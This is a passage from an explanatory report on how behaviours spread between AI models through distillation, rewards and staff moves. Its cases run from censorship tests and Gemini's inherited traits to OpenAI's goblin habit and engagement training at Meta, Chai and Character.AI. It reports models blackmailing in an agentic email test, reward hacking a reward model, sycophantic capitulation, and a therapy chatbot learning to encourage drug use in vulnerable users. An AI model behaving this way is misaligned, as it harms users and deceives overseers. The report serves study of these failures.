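CTGT published its questions, the models' answers and the judges' scores, so others can check the scoring. But Penligent points out that CTGT did not release the adapters, the files containing the changes that training made to the students. Visitors to CTGT's website can ask its models a few questions, but nobody outside the company can repeat the full test on DeepSeek's student.

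### Four explanations for the missing censorship

Critics commenting on Gorlla's post called the result self-evident, since lessons on option pricing have nothing to do with Tiananmen. A CTGT researcher fairly replied that only unrelated lessons can test for hidden transfer, because a student that saw censored answers could copy them. A larger problem is that self-written hints worked about as well as DeepSeek's, so there's no evidence that anything distinctive to DeepSeek reached the student. If the student had picked up DeepSeek's style, for example, but not its censorship, the result would be stronger evidence about censorship in particular.

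The training data may have been too narrow to pass on the refusals. In Askin and colleagues' study, math problems transferred less misalignment than broader prompts did, although training on science questions alone changed Tang and Yen's student models.

The two models also come from different families, which Gorlla gives as a reason to expect no transfer. But harm avoidance passed from Qwen3 to Granite, even though those models are from different families too.

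A third possible explanation is the type of fine-tuning. DeepSeek's hints were short and the student wrote the text that followed them, so DeepSeek had little opportunity to influence the student's choice of words.

Finally, DeepSeek's censorship may not affect what it writes about finance, much as a backdoor has little effect on text a model writes when the trigger is absent. In that case, even thousands of full answers about option pricing might not pass the censorship to a model trained on them.

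Researchers could separate these explanations by retraining a copy of DeepSeek to answer political questions openly, then training two otherwise identical student models, one from the censored version and one from the open version. They would repeat this, changing one feature of CTGT's design at a time and keeping the amount of training constant.

| Explanation | Change to CTGT's design |
|---|---|
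| Finance is too narrow | Teach a wide range of everyday subjects, still without politics |
| The models come from different families | Use a student that starts from DeepSeek's own base model |
| Hints carry too little | Train on DeepSeek's full answers to the same finance problems |
| Finance never touches the trait | Add finance problems about Chinese banks, property and official statistics |

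If the censored teacher's student became more evasive than the open teacher's student after one of these changes, that would support the explanation in the same row. The effect might appear only when two changes are combined, so combinations would need testing too.

CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student based on Qwen. If the teacher is DeepSeek again, the test would not show whether it matters that teacher and student share a model family, because DeepSeek and Qwen, though both Chinese, have different starting weights. Qwen's base models also show some censorship before any distillation, so the test would need a neutral teacher for comparison.

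### Hereditary traits in Gemini

Other experiments in 2026 used much more of the teacher's writing. They grew out of work by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind on why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the bad behavior. Their June post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, examines three "hereditary traits" that Gemini showed after its first round of fine-tuning and other models did not. Gemini expressed distress, doubted that documents dated 2026 could be genuine, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

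To find the source of the traits, Engels and Nanda swapped parts of Gemini's training with parts of OLMo's, since OLMo lacked them. Gemini 3 Flash still blackmailed and disputed dates when trained on OLMo's prompts with answers from a larger Gemini model. It did neither when trained on the same prompts with the answers from OLMo's own training data, so the difference came from the teacher model that wrote the answers.

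For both traits, the researchers found small sets of prompts where the choice of teacher determined whether the student picked up the trait. Having a different model answer those prompts removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. This may be because the teacher's other answers also carry the trait, and deletion adds no good answers to counteract it.

### Distress, blackmail and censorship between model families

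An independent researcher then tried to reproduce the effect with models that anyone can download, mostly pairing teachers and students from different families. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data, and the students trained on the answers. According to *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), a later study of how such traits spread, the experiments found that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can all pass to a student, even after filtering removes the answers that obviously display them.

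Google's Gemma 3 was the teacher for negative emotion. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) had found that fine-tuning makes Gemma more prone to distress but Qwen and OLMo less prone to it. In that paper's test, a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the strongest negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers averaged 0.68, even though a filter had removed every answer with any detectable negative emotion. A stricter filter that removed twice as many answers lowered the average only to 0.63. Both scores were well above that of a student taught by Llama, but most of the emotional replies from Gemma's student scored only 1 or 2.

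The student might have learned from the answers that it was Gemma and then behaved as it expected Gemma to. The researcher tested this by removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma. A student trained on the remaining answers no longer identified itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

Blackmail passed from the teacher, Gemma 4, to one student and not to others. In the test, an AI agent with access to company email discovers an executive's affair and can use it for blackmail. Gemma 4 did so almost every time. The rate in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super rose from 4.7% before training to 25.8% afterward, averaged over three runs. A Qwen student stayed at 0% to 1%. A small Llama student reached 3% at most, but it often wrote gibberish in this test, so its low score is weak evidence that it didn't inherit the behavior.

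About 4% of the prompts involved role-play. Deleting them left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26.2%, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered the rate to 8.7%. This matches what Engels and Nanda found in Gemini. It's also better evidence of the teacher's influence than the rise from 4.7%, because both students trained on the same prompts.

The censorship experiment bears most directly on CTGT's result. It used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and a Llama model with 3 billion weights as the student. The teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts it was asked about, on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. A filter for China-sensitive material flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples, which the researcher removed. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, up from 1% before this training. Some of that 34-point increase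 might come from training a small model on any teacher's answers, rather than from Qwen in particular.

The researcher then added 660 prompts about China. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to around 5% when Gemma answered them honestly. *R1dacted* (2025) had already explored how different ways of putting censored examples into a student's data affect what it learns.

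If the Llama result holds up in a comparison with a neutral teacher, a change of model family between teacher and student can't by itself explain why CTGT's student remained uncensored. The subject matter, the type of training and the amount of it could still explain this, as could the student's size, since GPT-OSS-120B has forty times as many weights as the Llama student. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content in the 20,000 prompts may transmit the censorship, even though almost none of it concerns China. CTGT's finance training data had no such political content.

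The doubts about dates could not be tested between families, because none of the open teachers showed them. A fourth trait, motivated reasoning, did pass. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a Qwen teacher trained to favor gambles. The teacher sometimes invented justifications for breaking a rule against taking gambles, and students from the Gemma and Llama families also became motivated reasoners. The trait can transfer even when the training dilemmas allow either choice, so no answer in the data breaks a rule.

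### Weights, text and services

These results bear on the Trump administration's debate over how to handle Chinese open models. Semafor reports that officials worry that the models could contain hidden backdoors, for which there is no solid evidence, and that their large-scale use could spread Beijing's worldview. Whether an American product inherits a Chinese model's behavior depends on how its developer used that model.

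Using another model's weights carries the greatest risk, since the product starts with any censorship already in place. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that the freely available version of Qwen is censored. Many developers build on that version, including NVIDIA for some of its Nemotron models. Tests in English can miss censorship. MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest in English but much more censored when asked the same questions in Chinese. Backdoors are also a greater concern with weights than with text.

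If a company uses a Chinese model only as an online service, its own models inherit nothing, though its users see any censored answers. Chinese services often add blocking systems outside the model, so a refusal may not come from the model itself. If the company trains its own model on the service's replies, that model may learn refusals from the blocking systems as well as from the Chinese model.

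Training on a Chinese model's text falls between the two. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the student told far fewer falsehoods on censored subjects than R1 did. CTGT's result is reassuring for a company that wants a few hundred short corrections on a technical subject, but much less so for one that trains on tens of thousands of full answers to general questions, as the Llama student did. Such a company could compare its student with one taught by an uncensored model, and have the uncensored model answer the politically sensitive prompts.

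## A rewarded persona that spread through OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Companies also pass behavior between their own models, sometimes without meaning to. Over several months, OpenAI's GPT-5 models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) attributes the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Unlike most of the studies above, this case involves products in everyday use, and the investigators could search training records that outsiders don't see.

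### How OpenAI found the source

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff were checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Since GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words may still have been rare, and OpenAI didn't find how often they appeared alarming.

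GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI broke the figures down by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. If no response contains more than one mention, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to contain one:

(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78.

The first fraction is Nerdy's rate of mentions, about 27 times the average for all responses. The second is the rate for all other responses, about a third of the average. If Nerdy responses tended to repeat the word, the true ratio is lower.

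This ratio doesn't measure the effect of training. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead any model to mention goblins occasionally. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more often about fantasy games. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, but a trend could also appear mainly where a prompt encourages playfulness. The clustering was most useful for helping the investigators decide where to look next.

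OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

The subject matter can't explain the difference in scores, because both kinds of answer came from the same task. But the reward may have favored the playful writing around the word "goblin" rather than the word itself. Scoring an answer twice, once as written and once with "goblin" swapped for a plainer noun, would distinguish between the two effects. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored mentions of creatures.

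### From one prompt to all of them

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in place, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Mentions can rise this way and still be heavily concentrated under the Nerdy prompt. In an invented example, if mentions rise from 20 to 100 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.2 to 1 without it, both rates grow fivefold, but the first is still a hundred times the second.

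The spread was much more uneven in the released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from an OpenAI chart comparing goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Decrease |

Mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under the default personality. OpenAI doesn't explain how this difference fits with the parallel rise. The chart compares two finished models in public use, and their other training and the questions users asked them may also have differed. Still, the increases were largest in the personalities that sound most like Nerdy.

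A later experiment suggests why resemblance might matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of small Qwen and Llama models to mention goblins, training each copy under a different one of 15 system prompts. They then tested every copy under the other prompts. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many of the other prompts, while copies trained under some of the other prompts mostly did so only under their own.

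Before this training, the researchers had measured how much each prompt changed the model's activations compared with its default prompt. They ran the same test for three other behaviors, including flattery and cheating on coding tasks. The further a prompt was from the default, the less the behavior spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, where 1 would be a perfect match. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona influences its behavior under every prompt, so training that changes this persona affects behavior under all of them.

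To test this idea, they first trained a model to respond to web text under a playful prompt as it would under the default one. They then taught it a new behavior and measured how much more often the behavior appeared under the training prompt than under others. The first round of training reduced this gap from 26.0 points to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins, so the goblin habit remained largely tied to the training prompt.

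Earlier training can also make later habits spread further. In every combination of behaviors the researchers tried, fine-tuning a model first under the default prompt made a behavior it later learned under another prompt less confined to that prompt. The gap between prompts shrank most, from 63.5 points to 4.8, when both rounds taught the model to mention goblins, but some of that drop is expected because the first round had already taught the habit under the default prompt. These models learned from examples that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward, so the experiment supports the general explanation but does not reproduce OpenAI's case.

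Traits can also stay closely tied to a prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that scored low on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism until an invented word appeared in its system prompt. All three scores then rose to near the top of the scale.

### From one model to the next

OpenAI attributes the growth of the habit to a feedback loop. The Nerdy reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common. OpenAI then fine-tunes on some of the model's answers, which makes goblins more likely even when no reward favors them. If the newly trained model's answers go into a later dataset, the process repeats.

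In this loop, the habit spreads in two ways. It can spread from one prompt to all the others within a model without anyone copying data, because the same weights produce every answer. It also spreads from one model to another through reused text, which can affect a successor that never trained with the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI saw mentions rise both with and without the prompt as training went on, which is fairly direct evidence of spread within a model. The inference that the reward caused both increases is well supported, but confirming it would take a second training run without the reward, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

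The habit may also have spread through reused text, but this is less certain. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the habit from these examples, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or report training a version without them.

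GPT-5.5 could also have picked up the habit by starting from the weights of an earlier model that had it. Or it may have been trained with the same reward, since OpenAI hadn't found the problem when GPT-5.5's training began. OpenAI's account doesn't rule out either possibility.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether particular training examples caused a behavior in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model replied that he did not invent it. The researchers suspected the cause was about 250 training examples that correctly rejected false claims, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. They trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, and both changes made the false denials less common. OpenAI could run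 the same test on the creature examples, although retraining a model the size of GPT-5.5 would cost far more.

### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the earlier shares, retiring Nerdy would have caused a large drop even if the model itself had not changed. If the model had kept mentioning goblins at its usual rate under the other personalities, and Nerdy's former users had begun to see them at that same rate, total mentions would have fallen to 0.333 / 0.975, or about 34% of their previous level.

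Retiring the personality also came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

OpenAI addressed the habit in Codex by instructing GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instruction appeared in code OpenAI had posted online. It suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

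OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. This addresses both parts of the loop, but the filter may not be enough. Engels and Nanda found that deleting prompts didn't remove some of Gemini's inherited traits, but having another model answer those prompts did. A single word should be easier to remove than a broad tendency, but the remaining answers could still pass on the playful style that produced the goblins. A model with that style might start repeating a different image.

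Another option is to prevent a habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues penalized changes to a chosen reference persona during training. In a reinforcement learning experiment, this reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how answers are scored, from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The researchers didn't test the penalty on a goblin habit learned through a reward.

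OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and newer models have followed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the fixes lasted. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

### Why flattery would be harder to trace

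"Goblin" is rare in most conversations, so a simple text search can reveal even a modest increase. OpenAI could also sort responses by personality, compare reward scores for answers written during training, and search GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Without the reward scores, OpenAI might have stopped at the Nerdy prompt, a plausible but incomplete explanation.

Before OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning goblins, outsiders could study the habit only through the models' replies. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written during that time, describes an attempt to reproduce it with short questions. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. GPT-5.5 also gave ten answers about fantasy and adventure without mentioning goblins. The post presents these results as evidence against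 a cause in reward training.

However, the same post quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which confirmed the rise in its own traffic. The short questions probably missed the habit because they didn't call for metaphors. One commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor reported goblins in every other turn of a conversation. An auditor who doesn't know how a trait was rewarded can easily test for it in the wrong setting.

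*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun. Other rewards might instead cause slight changes in formatting, confidence or tool use. The essay also claims that such subtle leaks are probably much more common than the ones people notice, which is plausible, but no measurements support it.

Some traits, such as flattery, would be harder to trace. Wu and colleagues note that counting phrases measures only surface language, while identifying flattery requires comparing what a model endorsed with what the situation warranted. "Great question" may be harmless, and a reply with no stock praise can still flatter someone by agreeing with a false belief. To repeat OpenAI's audit for flattery, investigators would need a person or another model to judge every answer, and errors in those judgments could hide a small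 effect.

Flattery may also have no single source. People often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views, so many reward signals could each favor agreement slightly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI had no single word to search for to detect that flattery.

Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF to trace behaviors that a keyword search would miss. A language model describes every training prompt and answer in short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given an unwanted answer, the tool finds training answers with similar descriptions and counts which features their prompts share. Tülu 3 had a habit of writing code that users hadn't requested, and TURF traced this to formal language in the training prompts. The word "elucidate", for instance, appeared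 about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset.

A search of this kind could look for flattering answers and the prompts that go with them. But TURF covers only fine-tuning data. A habit that begins with a reward, as the goblins did, may not appear in that data until a developer adds the model's answers to it.

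## Character.AI and Google: engagement-seeking and the movement of staff

Training on users' reactions can teach a model to flatter people. It can also teach engagement-seeking, a tendency to keep people talking or bring them back whether or not this helps them. Companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or entertainment, are an obvious place to look for this tendency because their developers often measure success by how long and how often people chat. Character.AI is one of the best known. Its founders worked on conversational models at Google, left to start the company and returned to Google in 2024, which raises the question of whether staff can carry a disposition from one company's models to another's.

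### How users' behavior becomes a training signal

A developer can learn which replies keep people talking without asking anyone to rate them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, did this with millions of its users' conversations. The researchers labeled each reply by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and unengaging if the user left. A small reward model learned to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%.

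The chatbot's own weights stayed the same, so a copy of them would not include the reward model's preferences. But anyone who trained a new model on the app's conversations would be using replies that the reward model had picked. Irvine and colleagues planned to do this by repeatedly retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

Meta has used a similar loop to train the models themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's models wrote several replies to each message in a sample of real messages, and the best reply became a training example if its score was high enough. The main score came from a reward model that had learned from trained raters' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Two smaller models also helped select the examples by predicting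 whether the user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Training started from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1, so a habit of one character model would probably reach the next through the selected replies and the reward models rather than through copied weights.

Meta tested each new model against the previous one by randomly assigning users to one or the other for a week. Seven of the eight models it released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The exception was version 12, which reduced usage by 2.9% even though the reward model scored its replies in users' conversations higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and they now try to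 keep the share of replies scored higher below 65%.

These tests are good evidence that the new models changed how people behaved, but weaker evidence of an engagement-seeking disposition, because people may also stay longer with a chatbot that has simply improved. Over the same 15 versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Long conversations also don't always mean that users are enjoying themselves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out that people angry at a chatbot's attempt to stop them leaving may write more to complain.

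The choice of signal affects which habit a model learns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that rewarded an assistant for replies likely to receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in how much this reward counted. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the middle version received 9.7% more of them and the strongest 28% more. The replies became more positive and bubbly, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Giving hearts too much weight also produced needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which a reward for long conversations would be unlikely to teach. The farewells probably appeared because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

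The first version had the same training without the heart reward, so it is the baseline in this experiment. Few companies publish a comparison that isolates the effect of a reward based on users' behavior this clearly.

User feedback can also teach a model to treat some people worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapy chatbot, and some users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave everyone else ordinary advice.

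This resembles a backdoor that nobody planted, with signs of vulnerability as the trigger. The trained models often scored no higher than before on standard tests for flattery. If the trait passes to student models the way backdoors do, the model's conversations with ordinary users might pass on little of it, while those with vulnerable users could pass on a lot. But the experiment made vulnerable users easy to spot, and real users may give fewer clues. The researchers asked for descriptions that implied the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

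### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering and led it to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the adjustments weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so the ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI hasn't proven that they did.

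Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks specifically tested for flattery, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. OpenAI had therefore relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, and a trait that people enjoy in the short term can easily pass both stages.

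Restoring the old weights removed the update from ChatGPT, but it would not by itself remove the flattering conversations, or users' ratings of them, from OpenAI's records. Training a later model on those records could bring back some of the flattery. OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded them from later training.

### A test of whether flattery passes to a student

Flattery can pass from teacher models to a student model through data that contains no obvious flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one form of flattery, in which a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged the answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. Each model's score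 is the percentage of challenges after which it switched to a wrong answer.

The OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights gave in 12% of the time after its first round of fine-tuning. Its developers then used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled better and the other worse. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the better answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the worse one. Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo on only these pairs, first with the original labels and then with the labels swapped.

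| Preference training | How often OLMo gave in |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All the pairs | 32% |
| Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| Qwen pairs only, labels swapped | 0.6% |

The last two students saw exactly the same text, so the large difference between them must come from which teacher's answers the training favored. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers and found that the students' scores rose with

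ln(s_C / s_R),

where s_C is how often the teacher of the better answers gives in and s_R is how often the teacher of the worse answers does. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the value is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. Swapping the labels makes it −3.1. This quantity accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' scores. In this kind of training, the student learns from the contrast between two teachers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers alone raised OLMo's score by less than half as much.

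The researchers found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user's objection. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. Agreement with the user's views was about equally common in the better answers (5.9%) and the worse ones (6.4%). Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, which suggests the signal is spread across the whole dataset.

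The experiment doesn't completely isolate flattery as the inherited trait. Larger models tend to give in more often, so the teachers also differed in size and ability. Students might give in because of some other effect of preferring a larger model's answers. A stricter test would use two versions of one teacher that differ only in how readily they give in.

Blank and colleagues tested only this form of flattery. Neither they nor the teams at Chai and Meta tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's tendency to prolong conversations. A developer could test this by having an engagement-tuned model and its untuned original answer the same everyday questions, then training a student on each set of answers.

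### From Google to Character.AI and back

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character.AI, previously worked on chatbots at Google. According to a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in Character.AI, De Freitas created a chatbot called Meena and led work on a later model, LaMDA. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit against both companies, summarizes what happened next, based on the plaintiff's complaint. The two men wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023, Character.AI began using Google's cloud service and specialized chips.

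Character.AI measured engagement and used it in training. a16z wrote that active users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform and that the company fed their conversations back into its model. As an investor, a16z had an interest in making this feedback loop sound powerful, and it did not say which conversations Character.AI selected or what Character.AI rewarded.

In August 2024, Google bought a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's existing language-model technology and rehired both founders. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* gives the price as $2.7 billion in cash. Google told Reuters that a small number of Shazeer's colleagues were joining too. ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*, a summary of a talk by a Character.AI engineer, puts the total at 32 researchers, including the entire pretraining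 team.

The team that fine-tuned models on users' preferences stayed at Character.AI. A companion chatbot probably acquires most of its engagement-seeking from such fine-tuning, so the deal is less likely to have brought the trait to Google. The founders would still have known how the company did this fine-tuning. Character.AI moved toward open-source base models in 2025, so its later chatbots may share few or no weights with the ones its founders built.

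It is disputed whether any weights moved the other way, from Google to Character.AI. The plaintiff alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". According to a16z and the engineer's talk, Character.AI built its own models from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can train a model from random weights using a design and methods that its staff developed elsewhere.

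| What moved | Google to Character.AI, 2021–2023 | Character.AI to Google, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Established: the two founders | Established: the two founders and other researchers |
| Ideas | Very likely, since the founders had worked on LaMDA | Likely, but it is unclear which ideas Google used |
| License | Alleged: Google contributed intellectual property | Established: a non-exclusive license |
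| Cloud service | Established: Google called itself a service provider in court | None reported |
| Weights | Alleged, and at odds with Character.AI's account | Unclear: the license may have covered them |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, mostly ones playing *Game of Thrones* characters. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to the app and that its design was defective because the characters behaved too much like people. They imitated stuttering, appeared to be typing and often insisted that they were human.

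Google did not operate the app, so Garcia needed a legal theory connecting Google to the harm. One theory was that Google had supplied a component part of the app. Under Florida law, a supplier can be liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial role in building the part into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

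In May 2025, the judge allowed this claim to proceed. She held that Google would not have supplied a part if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Garcia said the app could not have existed without Google's cloud service and chips, and the judge accepted this as support for the claim that Google had helped build its models into the app.

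The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. This claim requires that Google had actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Garcia pointed to Google employees who had warned, while LaMDA was in development, that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. It did not have to prove this in May 2025, because a judge deciding whether a case can go ahead assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that the judge could not consider what either company had done since 2021 to address the employees' concerns. Such evidence might have changed the outcome at a later stage.

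JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and that the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The 2025 order therefore shows what a plaintiff may allege about a model's origins, but not what Character.AI's models inherited from Google.

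Whether a company is liable for a chatbot's behavior is also a separate question from whether the chatbot inherited that behavior. Google's cloud service helped Garcia's legal argument, but the characters would presumably have behaved the same way on another company's servers. A researcher who remembers how to make a chatbot charming could influence a new model even if the old employer supplied nothing. The defect Garcia alleged, a manner so human that people take it too seriously, could also arise in almost any model trained on human dialogue.

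### What would show that staff carry a disposition

Shazeer has returned to Google and, according to Futurism, is a vice president at Google DeepMind and a co-leader of its Gemini models. He could plausibly have influenced how Gemini talks to people, but his job title doesn't show that he did.

Internal documents would be much better evidence. Two companies might independently ask raters to prefer warm replies, but they are unlikely to write the same odd example into their instructions or build a reward with the same unusual flaw. If such a match appeared soon after a researcher changed jobs, it would be strong evidence that an idea had moved. To show that the idea also changed the model's behavior, the new employer would have to train one version with the borrowed instructions and another without them.

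Outsiders without access to documents could measure the new employer's models before and after the staff arrived. They would also need a similar company that made no such hire, because chatbots across the industry may be changing in the same direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that they count how many replies to casual messages end in a question:

| | Before the hire | After the hire | Change |
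|---|---|---|---|
| Company that hired the staff | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Similar company | 22% | 33% | +11 points |

Only the 4-point difference between the two changes could be due to the new staff, and anything else that changed at the first company in the same period could also have caused it.

The Google deal would be a difficult case for this method because the license and the researchers arrived together, and a change in Gemini afterward could come from either. The founders had also helped build Google's earlier chatbots, so a resemblance between Gemini and Character.AI's models might date back to LaMDA. Google could get a clearer answer by comparing models the returning researchers worked on with models from the same period that they didn't work on.

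Published research makes it even harder to identify the influence of staff who move between companies. Three of the researchers who described Meta's engagement training now work at OpenAI or xAI. If either company started choosing training examples by predicting whether users would reply, the researchers it hired might have brought the idea, but other employees could also have read about it in Nie and colleagues' paper.

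### Inflection's staff at Microsoft

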